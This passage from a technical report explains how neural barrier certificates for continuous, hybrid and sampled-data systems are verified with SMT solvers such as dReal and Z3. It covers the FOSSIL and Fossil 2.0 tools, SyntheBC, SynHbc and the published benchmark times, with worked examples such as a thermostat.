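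In the running example, x' = −x, W has the form ax². Every run moves towards 0, so any positive a fits the data. With a = 1 and ℓ = 1, the certificate is again x² − 1.

Step 3 requires more than a barrier certificate needs, because W has to fall throughout the region between the two sets, not only where B = 0. The proof therefore shows both that the car is safe and that it returns to the initial set from any state in the ellipse, since W cannot fall forever at a rate above 10⁻⁶ and stay positive. But a safe system that never returns to its initial set cannot pass this test, whatever the template.

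### How dReal searches for a violation

A barrier condition is a statement about all states in some set. To check it with an SMT solver, one negates it and asks whether a violating state exists. The three conditions become three queries:

- Is there an initial state with B > 0?
- Is there an unsafe state with B ≤ 0?
- Is there a state with B = 0 and ∇B·f ≥ 0?

If none of the queries has a solution, B is a certificate. Step 3 above replaces the third query with one that omits the condition B = 0, which makes the search easier because the zero level set is very thin. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, found that the query with B = 0 was the bottleneck in their verification.

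dReal answers such queries with interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed bounds on a formula over a whole box of states. In the running example, step 3 with W = x² asks for an x with 0.5 ≤ |x| ≤ 2 and

2x(x + u) ≥ −10⁻⁶, where u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x).

The condition on |x| allows x to be positive or negative. A Boolean solver inside dReal picks one case at a time, say positive x, between 0.5 and 2. There u lies between −4 and −1, so interval arithmetic puts x + u between −3.5 and 1 and the product between −14 and 4, which makes a violation seem possible. The product is actually −2x², which lies between −8 and −0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it treats the x in "x + u" and the x inside u as if they could have different values.

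dReal then prunes the box, using a constraint to shrink it. For positive x, the query requires x + u ≥ 0, to within a millionth. Since x is at most 2, u must be at least −2, and because u = −2x here, x is at most 1. Repeating the argument with x ≤ 1 gives x ≤ 0.5, and repeating it once more gives x ≤ 0.25, which lies outside the box, so the box is empty. The same steps show that the box for negative x is empty, and dReal returns "unsatisfiable".

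If pruning stalls, dReal splits the box in two and continues with each half. Splitting alone would also have worked here, because with cuts at 0.875 and 1.25, the upper bound on the product is negative on all three pieces. The search ends when every box is empty or when a box smaller than a preset size remains.

### What "delta-satisfiable" means

A surviving box does not prove that a violation exists, because the bounds may simply be too loose. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, worked out what such a solver can guarantee. For a small positive number δ, they weaken the query by allowing each equation or inequality to fail by up to δ. The condition f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ, and f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ. The solver then gives one of two answers:

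- "Unsatisfiable": the original query has no solution.
- "Delta-satisfiable": the weakened query has a solution.

The first answer proves the barrier condition. The second may be a false alarm, because the weakened query can have a solution even when the original has none. In that case, either answer is correct under the definition.

This relaxation makes the problem solvable. No algorithm can decide every query that contains sines, but Gao and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem is decidable for a wide class of functions if every variable has bounds. For polynomials, exponentials and sines, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, given a technical limit on how deeply the formulas nest functions.

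Some false alarms disappear when δ is smaller. The function x² − 3.9995 is a valid certificate for the running example, but only barely, because the unsafe states begin at x² = 4. With δ = 0.001, the conditions in the weakened safety query are x² ≥ 3.999 and x² ≤ 4.0005, which x = 2 satisfies. With δ = 0.0001, they are x² ≥ 3.9999 and x² ≤ 3.9996, which no x can satisfy, so dReal must return "unsatisfiable".

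Other false alarms can persist however small δ is. The time derivative of B = x² − 1 is −2x², so the query "is there a state where B rises?" has no solution. But at x = 0 the derivative is exactly 0, so the weakened query always has one. dReal therefore cannot reliably confirm a condition that holds with no margin. Step 3 avoids this point by leaving out the initial set. On the rest of the region the derivative is at most −0.5, so the weakened query has no solution there when δ is 0.001.

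Gao and colleagues argue that a system can hardly count as safe in practice if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. This argument is good for queries about the system's actual runs but weaker for barrier conditions, where a false alarm may result from a poorly chosen B. The system in the example is safe by a wide margin, and replacing x² − 3.9995 with x² − 1 removes the alarm. In a loop like the one above, a false alarm only adds time, because the state that dReal returns is used as another starting point for a simulation.

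### How Z3 decides polynomial queries exactly

Z3, another SMT solver, does not use a tolerance δ. For polynomial queries, both of its answers are exact, so any solution it returns is a real violation. It cannot handle tanh or sine, which rules it out for the car. It can handle ReLU, because each ReLU is a choice between two linear formulas.

Jovanović and de Moura (2012), in *Solving Non-Linear Arithmetic*, describe the method. It assigns values to the variables one at a time, and when it reaches a contradiction it works out which other values would fail for the same reason. Take the running example with a control error e of at most 0.5. The query for the third condition is

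x² − 1 = 0, −2x² + 2xe ≥ 0, e² ≤ 0.25.

Suppose the solver first sets x = 1. The second constraint then requires e ≥ 1, which violates the third. The solver generalises from this conflict. For positive x, the second constraint means e ≥ x, so the two constraints cannot both hold when x > 0.5, and the solver adds x ≤ 0.5 to the problem. The other root, x = −1, fails in the same way, so the solver also rules out every x below −0.5. No x with x² = 1 remains, so the query is unsatisfiable and the system is safe for all such errors.

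The solver can work with irrational values. For the certificate x² − 2, it represents the boundary point √2 as the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2, and computes with that description instead of a rounded decimal.

Because Z3 is exact, its performance depends on the form of the candidate. Peruffo and colleagues gave it five polynomial candidates that the sum-of-squares package SOSTOOLS had found numerically. Z3 confirmed one, found a counterexample to another and exceeded the 60-second time limit on the other three. The researchers attribute the timeouts to coefficients that have many decimal digits and differ greatly in size.

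### Run times and why they grow

The table shows selected results for the car. Each row averages 30 runs of the whole procedure, each started from different random simulations.

| Hidden neurons | Rounds to find W | One dReal query for W (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
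| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

Each linear program took about 1 or 2 seconds, so simulation data and fitting were never the bottleneck. The running time of dReal does not rise steadily with network size, and Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to its pruning and splitting heuristics.

The weights probably matter too. In a sum of tanh neurons, neuron i has output weight vᵢ and input weights whose absolute values add up to rᵢ. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so on a box with sides of length h, neuron i can change the sum by at most |vᵢ|rᵢh. Interval arithmetic adds up these changes even if the neurons largely cancel each other, so the width of its bound can reach Sh, where S is the sum of all the |vᵢ|rᵢ. If the condition holds with margin m, the boxes may need sides as short as m/S. A region with n state variables and sides of length L then needs up to about (LS/m)ⁿ boxes.

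This estimate ignores pruning, which can remove large boxes at once, but it shows why the number of states matters most. Doubling S multiplies the number of boxes by 4 for the car and by 64 for a system with six states. Under this estimate, a network of 700 neurons can also be easier to check than one of 300 if its weights are smaller or its margin is larger. Proving safety is the computationally hard case, as Zufferey (2016) points out. One small box is enough to show that a solution exists, but the solver may have to rule out exponentially many boxes to show that there is none.

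ReLU neurons also increase solving time. Each one is either active or inactive, so N neurons give up to 2ᴺ combinations, or about a million for 20 neurons. Many combinations are impossible, but the solver has to rule them out. For Z3, each remaining combination is a polynomial query. The classical exact method for such queries, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes doubly exponential time in the number of variables in the worst case. Jovanović and de Moura's procedure applies the slow step of this method only to the polynomials involved in a conflict.

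Measured checking times also grow with the number of state variables. In the tests by Peruffo and colleagues, an average Z3 check took 0.7 seconds with four or six state variables and 32 seconds with eight, although the dynamics and the certificates were linear. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) checked certificates that are ReLU networks, using dReal for nonlinear systems. Among certificates with one hidden layer, one with 32 neurons for a two-state system took 4 seconds to check, and one with only 20 neurons for a six-state system took five and a half hours, including the time to list the network's linear pieces.

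### What the proof covers, and what replaced the method

The proof for the car holds for unlimited time, but only for a straight path, a constant speed and steering that responds instantly. At a bend the angle error jumps, and the guarantee continues only if the new state is inside the ellipse for the next stretch of road. The proof also assumes that the car's software computes the same function as the formula in dReal. The simulations ran in MATLAB, whose exponentials may differ slightly from dReal's, but this does not affect the proof because the simulations are used only to propose candidates.

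A quadratic W gives only ellipses, which cannot separate sets with complicated shapes. Peruffo and colleagues later trained a neural network as the certificate instead, using the solver's counterexamples as extra training data. For large tanh networks, newer verifiers propagate bounds through the layers, which is much faster than giving the whole formula to a general solver.

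## FOSSIL: training a neural certificate on the verifier's counterexamples

Peruffo and colleagues replaced the quadratic template of the car proof with a small neural network, which they trained in a loop with an SMT solver. Abate, Ahmed, Edwards, Giacobbe and Peruffo turned the method into a software tool, presented in *FOSSIL* (2021). The tool finds barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions, which prove stability. A second release, Fossil 2.0, followed in 2023.

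The loop is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). It alternates between a learner, which proposes candidates, and a verifier, which proves or refutes them. One round runs as follows:

1. The learner trains the network on a finite set of sampled states.
2. A translator writes the network and its Lie derivative as formulas.
3. The verifier, an SMT solver, searches the whole region for a state that violates a barrier condition.
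4. If there is no such state, the loop ends and the formula is a certificate.
5. Otherwise a "consolidator" generates further points from the counterexample and adds them all to the samples, and the learner trains again.

The learner only has to evaluate the vector field f at each sampled state, so this loop needs no simulations, unlike the procedure for the car.

### The loss function

The training data fall into three batches: initial states, unsafe states and states from the whole region. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, add up one loss term per barrier condition:

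- the average of m(B(s)) over the sampled initial states s;
- the average of m(−B(s)) over the sampled unsafe states;
- the sum of m(∇B(s)·f(s)) over the samples with |B(s)| ≤ ε, divided by the number of samples from the whole region.

The third term uses a band around the zero level set, wide enough for random samples to land in it. The function m increases with its argument, so a violation raises the loss. With m = ReLU, training would stop as soon as every sample had the right sign. Peruffo and colleagues found that the resulting candidates barely satisfy the conditions at the samples, and the solver easily refutes them. They used a leaky ReLU instead, which keeps a small slope (10⁻⁴ in their tests) for values that are already correct. This pushes B further below 0 on initial states and further above 0 on unsafe ones. A cap on how much these correct values can lower the loss stops one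 condition from dominating the others.

The band creates a different problem because training can lower the third term by shaping B so that no sample lies in the band. Peruffo and colleagues saw this happen whatever the band's width, so they replaced the penalty with a reward for samples in the band at which B decreases. They also extended the band to every state with B ≥ −0.1, which encourages B to decrease everywhere outside the set too.

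As printed, however, the 2020 formulas have two weaknesses. The reward is flat wherever B rises at a rate above 0.1, so the third term has zero gradient at such counterexamples. The margin of 0.1 in the first two terms also has the wrong sign, so an initial state with B = 0.05 incurs no penalty even though it violates its condition. The solver still catches these errors, so they add training rounds but do not affect soundness. The 2023 loss penalises every violation again.

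### Activations and network size

A certificate for continuous time needs a gradient, which rules out plain ReLU in this method. Peruffo and colleagues mostly used polynomial activations, because the network is then a polynomial that either Z3 or dReal can handle. They divided a hidden layer into groups and raised the first group's outputs to the power 1, the second's to the power 2, and so on up to a chosen order. Networks with tanh or sigmoid activations can represent a wider range of functions, but they need a solver that supports those activations.

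The orders of successive layers multiply, so the degree grows quickly with depth, and two cubic layers in a row give a polynomial of degree 9. (The 2020 paper incorrectly gives the degree as the number of layers times the order, which would be 6.) Peruffo and colleagues therefore alternate polynomial layers with linear ones, which don't raise the degree and, in their experience, make training more reliable.

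For the two-state Darboux model, one of their test systems, the certificate network has three hidden layers of ten neurons, with linear, cubic and linear activations. It has about 230 weights but computes a cubic polynomial in two variables, which has only ten coefficients. The extra weights help training without lengthening the formula that the solver receives. Earlier researchers had reported that methods based on linear matrix inequalities failed on this model even with polynomials of degree 6. Since a cubic certificate was enough, those methods probably failed because of how they searched, not because the polynomials they allowed were too limited.

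FOSSIL's translator also rounds the coefficients, because training can leave values around 10⁻⁸ that slow the solver down. Rounding could make a valid certificate invalid, but the translator rounds before the solver checks the certificate, so the proof covers the rounded function.

### From one counterexample to many

The solver receives the negated barrier conditions, as in the car example. Peruffo and colleagues check the initial and unsafe states first, and only if both pass do they check the condition on the zero level set, which is slower. If that check times out, they search instead for a state with |B| < 0.05 at which B rises, which is usually easier because the region is thicker. Any state this search returns may be a false alarm, but it can still serve as training data.

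A single counterexample gives the learner little information, and generating more with the solver is slow because each one requires a new query. The consolidator instead scatters random points around the counterexample. Since B is continuous, many of them violate the same condition. It then moves the points towards larger violations: up the gradient of B for initial states, down it for unsafe states, and up the gradient of the Lie derivative near the zero level set. These steps take little computation because the training software already computes gradients.

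In the running example, x' = −x with initial states |x| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 2, suppose the initial samples are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the unsafe samples are −2.5 and 2.2, and the network has one square neuron. Training might produce B = x² − 0.2, which has the right sign at all five samples. The solver then finds the initial state x = 0.46, where B is positive, about 0.012. Gradient steps from there lead to x = 0.5, the edge of the initial set, where the violation reaches its maximum of 0.05. With this point added to the data, the learner might produce B = x² − 0.3, which passes all three queries.

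### The 2020 experiments

Peruffo and colleagues tested the loop on eight models, using dReal as the solver for the first four and Z3 for the rest. They compared it with an earlier neural method that trains on a large fixed data set and verifies the result only at the end. Times are in seconds, summed over all rounds.

| Model | States | Certificate network | Rounds | Learning | Checking | Earlier method: learning / checking |
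|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 3 layers of 10, cubic | 1 | 27.2 | 0.04 | 54.9 / 20.8 |
| Exponential | 2 | 10 neurons, cubic | 2 | 13.9 | 0.01 | 234 / 11.3 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 10 neurons, quadratic | 1 | 19.6 | 0.01 | 3,165 / 1,003 |
| Polynomial | 2 | tanh | 2 | 64.3 | 0.02 | 1,731 / 635 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 3 neurons, quadratic | 8 | 9.0 | 15.5 | – |
| Linear | 4 | 2 neurons, linear | 2 | 76.8 | 0.17 | – |
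| Linear | 6 | 2 neurons, linear | 2 | 74.9 | 1.3 | – |
| Linear | 8 | 2 neurons, linear | 2 | 95.8 | 74.6 | – |

The new method started from 500 or 1,000 samples, while the earlier one started from 65,000 to about 2.1 million. The earlier method's checking times are taken from its own publication and were measured on much faster hardware, so the comparison understates the speed-up. Counterexamples cannot explain all of the speed-up. The first candidate passed on the Darboux and obstacle models, so the solver never returned a counterexample, yet the obstacle model shows the largest speed-up. The gain on that model must come from the smaller data set, the loss function and the simpler formulas.

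Peruffo and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times and found certificates consistently. Most models needed the same number of rounds every time, but the hybrid model needed between 1 and 10.

The six- and eight-state results are more informative about solver speed than about safety, because both unsafe sets, as printed, lie entirely outside the ball of radius 4 that the study takes as its region. Any trajectory that stays in the region avoids them, regardless of the certificate.

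### What Fossil 2.0 added

The first FOSSIL proved stability and safety in continuous time. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) also handles both in discrete time and adds CVC5 as a solver option. It supports five further properties, in continuous time only, that combine reaching a target, avoiding unsafe states and remaining in a final set.

Reach-while-avoid, a typical property, requires the system to enter a goal set in finite time without touching an unsafe state on the way. The certificate is a function V that is at most 0 on the initial states and positive on the boundary of the safe set. Its Lie derivative must be at most −γ, for some fixed γ > 0, at every safe state outside the goal where V ≤ 0. V has a lower bound on the safe set, so it cannot fall at that rate forever, and the system must reach the goal.

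In the running example, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1 and take V = x² − 1. Outside the goal, its Lie derivative −2x² is at most −0.02. From x = 0.5, V has to fall by 0.24 to reach the goal, so the certificate proves that the system arrives within 12 time units. The actual time is about 1.6 units.

A system with this certificate can still leave the goal after reaching it, and can even become unsafe afterwards. Reach-avoid-remain rules that out with a second function, an ordinary barrier certificate that treats the goal as the initial set and the boundary of the final set as unsafe. If the final set is |x| ≤ 0.3, the function x² − 0.04 works. Edwards and colleagues use a separate network for each function because that makes the functions easier to find.

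They ran every benchmark ten times from different random starts and counted a run as a failure if it had not succeeded after 25 rounds, or after 100 for some properties that need two functions. Their results for safety were:

| System | States | Control inputs | Certificate network | Successful runs | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 8 | 0 | 10 linear neurons | 70% | 124 |
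| Continuous | 3 | 1 | 15 tanh neurons | 90% | 12.3 |
| Discrete | 2 | 0 | 2 square neurons | 100% | 0.62 |
| Discrete | 2 | 2 | 10 sigmoid, then 10 square | 100% | 0.21 |

The new version was also more reliable than the old one on the same networks. On a two-state safety problem with five sigmoid neurons, FOSSIL succeeded in one run out of ten and Fossil 2.0 in all ten. On another problem, with two layers of ten sigmoid neurons, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% and the mean time fell from 102 to 29 seconds. Edwards and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better loss function, better communication between learner and verifier, and cleaner code.

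The size of the systems the tool can handle has changed less. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2026), a later paper on the tool, still reports results for systems with at most eight state variables and identifies the SMT solver as the limit. The solver also limits the size of the certificate network, and the tool handles only deterministic models.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

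Fossil 2.0 can also train a controller. The controller's output enters the vector field f, so the controller's weights appear in the certificate's Lie derivative, and one gradient step can update both networks. The solver then checks the closed loop with the controller fixed.

To verify a control barrier function, the solver would have to check a query of the form "for every state there is an input", which scales poorly. Fixing the controller removes the "there is an input" part, but the proof then holds only for that controller.

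For properties with a target, Edwards and colleagues found that the certificate's loss gave the controller too little guidance, so they added the average cosine of the angle between the state vector s and the motion f(s). The cosine is −1 where the system heads straight for the origin, 0 where it circles and 1 where it moves directly away. Over 60 runs on six benchmarks, this term raised the success rate from 80% to 97% and cut the mean time from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds. It assumes that the target contains the origin, and it does not account for obstacles on the way.

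The controllers are simple. Almost all the benchmarks in the 2023 framework paper use linear feedback, which can be written as a network with linear activations but doesn't require a network. In a larger demonstration, Fossil 2.0 took 50 seconds to find a linear controller and two neural certificates for an inverted pendulum with two inputs. The certificates prove that the pendulum reaches a small box around the origin and then stays in a slightly larger one.

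*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* also trains both networks together, but it doesn't feed counterexamples back into training. Its tool, nncontroller, uses five ReLU neurons for the controller and ten neurons with a smoothed ReLU for the certificate. It samples a dense grid, with 65,536 points for the steering problem of the previous section, and trains until the loss is 0. The SMT solver iSAT3 then checks the result. If the check fails, the user raises the margins in the loss and continues training. For the car, the first pair of networks, trained with all three margins at 0, failed the check, but a pair trained to keep the Lie derivative below −0.01 near the boundary passed.

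A larger margin applies to every sample, whereas a counterexample shows where the candidate is wrong. Margins can also mislead, because multiplying B by 10 multiplies them all by 10 without changing which states B separates. The Lie derivative can also be strongly negative because the system moves fast, even if the motion is almost parallel to the boundary. A small error in the gradient's direction can then change the sign. To address this, nncontroller adds a loss term that divides the Lie derivative by the lengths of ∇B and f, leaving the cosine of the angle between them, which neither scaling nor speed affects.

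For the car, learning took 26 seconds on average and checking took 8. For two systems with three states, learning took about 13 and 15 minutes, and checking took 22 minutes and 1.7 hours. These times are hard to compare with Fossil 2.0's because the systems and networks differ.

The first controller that passed verification kept the car within the permitted 5 units of the path but let it settle far from the path. Adding more loss terms brought the car back toward the path in simulation, but the barrier certificate does not guarantee this improvement.

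### What a returned certificate guarantees

A barrier certificate from Fossil 2.0 means that the system is safe for all time, provided that the trajectory stays in the region under study, the solver's result is correct and the formulas describe the real system. Errors in the learner cannot invalidate the proof, because the solver checks every candidate.

In FOSSIL's Python interface, the user writes the dynamics twice, once for the training software and once for the solver. If the two versions disagree, the proof applies only to the solver's version.

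In their 2020 method, Peruffo and colleagues required only that the Lie derivative be at most 0 where B = 0. This relaxed condition is too weak to prove safety. An exact solver like Z3 would accept the false certificate x³ for the system x' = 1. Their cubic networks can represent x³ exactly, even if training is unlikely to produce it. The 2023 framework fixes this by requiring a strictly negative derivative.

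Fossil 2.0 stops after ten rounds by default. If it stops without finding a certificate, the user cannot tell whether the system is unsafe, the network is too small or the training was unlucky.

### Why the loop may not end

The first possibility is that the chosen network cannot represent any certificate. Theorems guarantee that a barrier certificate exists for many safe systems, but not that a network of ten neurons can represent it. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested three small architectures and found that a single linear layer was not enough for complex systems. The network size needed depended more on the dynamics than on the number of state variables.

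Even if the network is large enough, the counterexamples can continue forever. In the running example, suppose the learner lowers B = x² − c only until B is 0 at the latest counterexample, and the solver always returns the midpoint between that state and 0.5. The counterexamples are then 0.46, 0.48, 0.49, 0.495 and so on. The constant c approaches 0.25 but never reaches it, so no candidate is valid, although x² − 0.3 would end the loop. A margin prevents this. If the learner must achieve B ≤ −0.05 at every sampled initial state, then after the counterexample 0.46, c must be at least 0.26, and the next candidate passes.

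The same reasoning gives a general condition for termination. Suppose that in every round the learner achieves B ≤ −τ at all sampled initial states, and that no candidate B changes by more than L per unit of distance. A new counterexample in the initial set has B > 0, so it lies more than τ/L away from every earlier sample there. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. The argument for unsafe states is the same, and the condition on the zero level set needs a similar limit on how fast the Lie derivative changes. With τ = 0.05 and L = 1, the initial interval in the example can hold at most 20 counterexamples.

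Gradient descent does not ensure that either assumption holds. It can stall before it reaches the margin, or reach it by increasing the weights, which raises L. The number of possible counterexamples also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so such a guarantee may be useless in practice.

Edwards and colleagues point to another cause, dReal's false alarms, which can make the loop reject a valid candidate and keep running. A margin helps here too if it is larger than dReal's tolerance δ. Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶ and regard the false alarms as useful, because training on them makes the next candidate more robust.

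Most proposed remedies make success more likely but don't guarantee it. The extra points from the consolidator prevent slow sequences like the one above, and restarting from new random weights can rescue a stalled run. The set-based loss of Kranzlmüller and colleagues removes the loop between learner and verifier, because a loss of 0 is already a proof. But training may not reach 0, so termination then depends on the training itself.

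## Systems that switch modes, and controllers that act at intervals

A room warms according to one differential equation while its heater is on and cools according to another while it is off, and the temperature determines when the thermostat switches between them. The room and its thermostat form a hybrid system, the kind for which Prajna and Jadbabaie wrote their 2004 conditions. A digital neural controller turns even a simple plant into a hybrid system, because the network computes a new input only at certain moments and the plant keeps moving in between.

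### One function per mode

A hybrid system has a finite set of modes. Each mode has its own differential equation, called its flow, and a domain, which is the set of states where the system may remain in that mode. A guard is a set of states where the system may make a particular switch, but it has to switch only when the flow would otherwise take it out of the domain. A reset is a function that gives the state just after a switch.

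Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates*, state the barrier conditions with a separate function Bₘ for each mode m:

1. Bₘ ≤ 0 on the initial states of mode m;
2. Bₘ > 0 on the unsafe states of mode m;
3. the Lie derivative of Bₘ along the flow of mode m is negative wherever Bₘ = 0 in the domain;
4. if x lies in the guard of a switch from m to n and Bₘ(x) ≤ 0, then Bₙ ≤ 0 at the state after the reset.

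Their paper states the third condition with "at most 0", the relaxed form that is too weak for a general B. Safety follows by induction on the number of switches. Condition 3 keeps the current mode's function at or below 0 between switches, and condition 4 carries this over to the next mode.

Suppose the room's temperature x, in degrees, follows x' = 0.1(30 − x) with the heater on and x' = 0.1(10 − x) with it off, where time is in minutes. The "on" mode has the domain x ≤ 22 and switches off at 22. The "off" mode has the domain x ≥ 18 and switches on at 18. Neither switch changes the temperature. The room starts between 19 and 21 degrees with the heater off, and temperatures of 15 or below and 25 or above are unsafe. Two linear functions are enough:

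B_on = 17 − x, B_off = x − 23.

B_off is at most −2 on the initial states. In the "on" mode, the only unsafe states inside the domain are the cold ones, where B_on is at least 2. In the "off" mode, they are the hot ones, where B_off is at least 2. At 17 degrees with the heater on, the room warms by 1.3 degrees per minute, so B_on falls by 1.3 per minute. At 23 degrees with the heater off, B_off falls at the same rate. After either switch, the new mode's function equals −1. All four conditions hold, although neither function would work in both modes.

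The domains matter as much as the guards. Without the limit x ≤ 22, the model would allow the heater to stay on past 25 degrees, where B_on is negative. A badly written model can also make the proof meaningless. If the guard for switching off were x ≥ 22.5 but the domain still ended at 22, the modelled system could neither heat further nor switch off, so its run would end at 22 degrees. The certificate would still be valid for that model, but a real heater with that guard would keep heating past 22 degrees.

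### Neural certificates for continuous and hybrid benchmarks

The first neural barrier certificates did not cover hybrid systems. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, considered only continuous ones and wrote that their techniques could be adapted to hybrid systems "at least in principle". Their tool, nnbarrier, trains a network with one hidden layer of 5 to 20 neurons. The activation function is

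a(z) = z/2 + √(z²/4 + 0.0001),

a smooth curve close to ReLU. They call it Bent-ReLU.

To check the certificate, the SMT solver iSAT3 uses upper and lower bounds on the activation and its derivative, made of two to six straight pieces. An exact algebraic method confirms these bounds beforehand. Because the bounds are slightly loose, a valid certificate with small margins can fail the check. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues therefore raise the margins and continue training, as nncontroller does.

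They also limit the gradient of B during training. If B is too steep, the band around its zero level set is narrower than the gaps in the sampling grid, so no sample falls in the band and the Lie derivative goes unchecked there. On one example, their formula gave limits of 1.6 and 3.0 for the two grid spacings, but they relaxed the limit to 6.

The successor, SyntheBC, uses plain ReLU and two hidden layers, of 20 and 16 neurons. Zhao, Chen and colleagues encode the conditions as mixed-integer programs and solve them with the optimiser Gurobi. They stop at two layers because each layer contributes a factor of on/off variables to the gradient of B, so two layers already make the gradient quadratic. Gurobi doesn't have to find the exact optimum, because only the optimum's sign matters. If the best value found is 0.3 and the true optimum is within 90% of it, the optimum lies between 0.03 and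 0.57, so it is positive.

To account for switches, SyntheBC simulates runs from the initial states and trains the network B to be at most 0 along them. The set B ≤ 0 can also contain states that these runs don't cover, so Gurobi still has to check condition 4 separately. As printed, the formulas use the same weights before and after a switch, so one network serves all modes.

*Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents SynHbc, which instead trains a separate network for each mode. Each neuron multiplies two different linear functions of the state, whereas a square neuron multiplies one by itself. Each network is therefore a polynomial, which sum-of-squares programs can check. SynHbc then trains on any counterexamples, as FOSSIL does.

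In this report's sign convention, SynHbc replaces condition 4 with the inequality Bₙ(after the reset) ≤ γ(x)Bₘ(x) on the guard, where γ is a nonnegative polynomial. For the thermostat, when the heater switches off at 22 degrees, B_off is −1 and B_on is −5, so any constant γ up to 0.2 works but γ = 1 fails. SynHbc learns γ together with B. The verifier then fixes B and searches for a new γ, which is a convex problem.

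The table shows some of the published times. Each tool ran on different hardware, so the rows are not a race between them.

| Tool | System | States | Training (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnbarrier | Darboux, continuous | 2 | 341 | 21 |
| nnbarrier | Exponential and sine terms, continuous | 2 | 637 | 11 |
| nnbarrier | Obstacle avoidance, continuous | 3 | 3,165 | 1,003 |
| SyntheBC | Hybrid, polynomial | 2 | 33 | 3.2 |
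| SyntheBC | Hybrid, with a square root | 2 | 92 | 2.0 |
| SyntheBC | Quadcopter, continuous | 12 | 292 | 4.2 |
| SynHbc | Fastest hybrid case | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| SynHbc | Slowest hybrid case | 3 | 35 | 8.4 |
| SynHbc | Largest continuous case | 23 | 9.0 | 1,980 |

nnbarrier is the "earlier method" that Peruffo and colleagues compared with their own loop. They quote shorter training times for it on the first two systems than its own paper reports, so their speed-up there may be larger than their table suggests.

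SyntheBC certified ten of its eleven benchmarks, including all three hybrid ones. It failed only on a model of HIV transmission with a tiny initial set and a huge unsafe set, for which a sum-of-squares search found a quadratic certificate in under a second. SyntheBC trained at least ten times faster than nnbarrier on four continuous systems that both tools solved on the same machine. On a seven-state system, the activation function made a large difference to verification time. nnbarrier trained a candidate in under two hours, but neither iSAT3 nor Gurobi could check it within 24 hours. Gurobi took five seconds to check the ReLU network that SyntheBC trained for the same system.

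SynHbc certified all ten of its hybrid benchmarks, in 1.0 to 43.7 seconds each. The bilinear solver PENBMI certified five, each in less than 1.4 seconds. FOSSIL certified one, mostly because of limits on the input it accepts. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues, it handles only systems without resets whose mode depends on where the state is, and it looks for a single certificate for all modes. nnbarrier's failures on SyntheBC's hybrid benchmarks are also weak evidence against it, since it was built for continuous systems.

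The hybrid benchmarks have only two or three state variables, and none contains a neural controller. SynHbc also requires polynomial flows. *Learning Local Control Barrier Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2024) trains neural control barrier functions and derives a safe switching controller from them. VeriLHyS, by Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri, uses barrier certificates as one of several techniques to verify temporal-logic properties of hybrid systems.

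### What happens between samples

The continuous-time proofs for the neural controllers above assume that the network responds to the state at every instant. A real controller measures the state, evaluates the network and holds the output until the next sample (a zero-order hold). For example, the proof that dReal checked for the steering controller does not cover a car whose computer updates the steering ten times a second.

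In the running example, x' = x + u, the network computes u = −2x. Suppose that it samples every 0.1 units of time and that the last sample was s. The input stays at −2s, and t units of time later the state is

x = s(2 − eᵗ).

By the next sample, the state has reached 0.895s, compared with 0.905s under continuous feedback. For |s| ≤ 1, it therefore moves at most 0.105 between samples, and the held input differs from −2x by at most twice that, or 0.21. The sum-of-squares proof for B = x² − 1 covers every input error below 1, so it also covers this sampled controller. At the boundary, the Lie derivative of B is at most −2 + 2·0.21 = −1.58, instead of −2 under continuous feedback.

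Slower sampling can make the same network unsafe. With a period of 1.2, each sampled state is −1.32 times the previous one. Starting from 0.5, the state goes to −0.66, 0.87, −1.15, 1.52 and then −2.005, which is unsafe. The true limit for this controller is a period of ln 3, about 1.10. The error argument works only for periods up to about 0.405, because it treats the held input as an arbitrary error.

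### A margin that absorbs the drift

Most plants have no solution formula, so the drift needs a bound. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) bounds it by the elapsed time multiplied by the system's top speed. In the example, the speed |x + u| is at most 3 when |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 2, so the drift is at most 0.3. This bound is about three times the true drift, but the resulting input error of 0.6 is still below 1.

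For a general controller, they require at each sample that

∇B(x)·p(x, u) ≤ α(−B(x)) − ν,

where ν is a margin large enough to cover everything that can happen before the next sample. They compare four ways to compute it, for a steered vehicle avoiding an obstacle (a "unicycle") and for a spacecraft that must not point an instrument at the sun. With a period of 0.1, the margins that hold over the whole safe set are:

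| How the margin is computed | Unicycle | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants and an exponential drift bound (earlier work) | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 |
| Lipschitz constants and time multiplied by top speed | 570 | 2.9 |
| Largest change in the condition over the states reachable in one period | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Largest second derivative of B | 0.13 | 0.12 |

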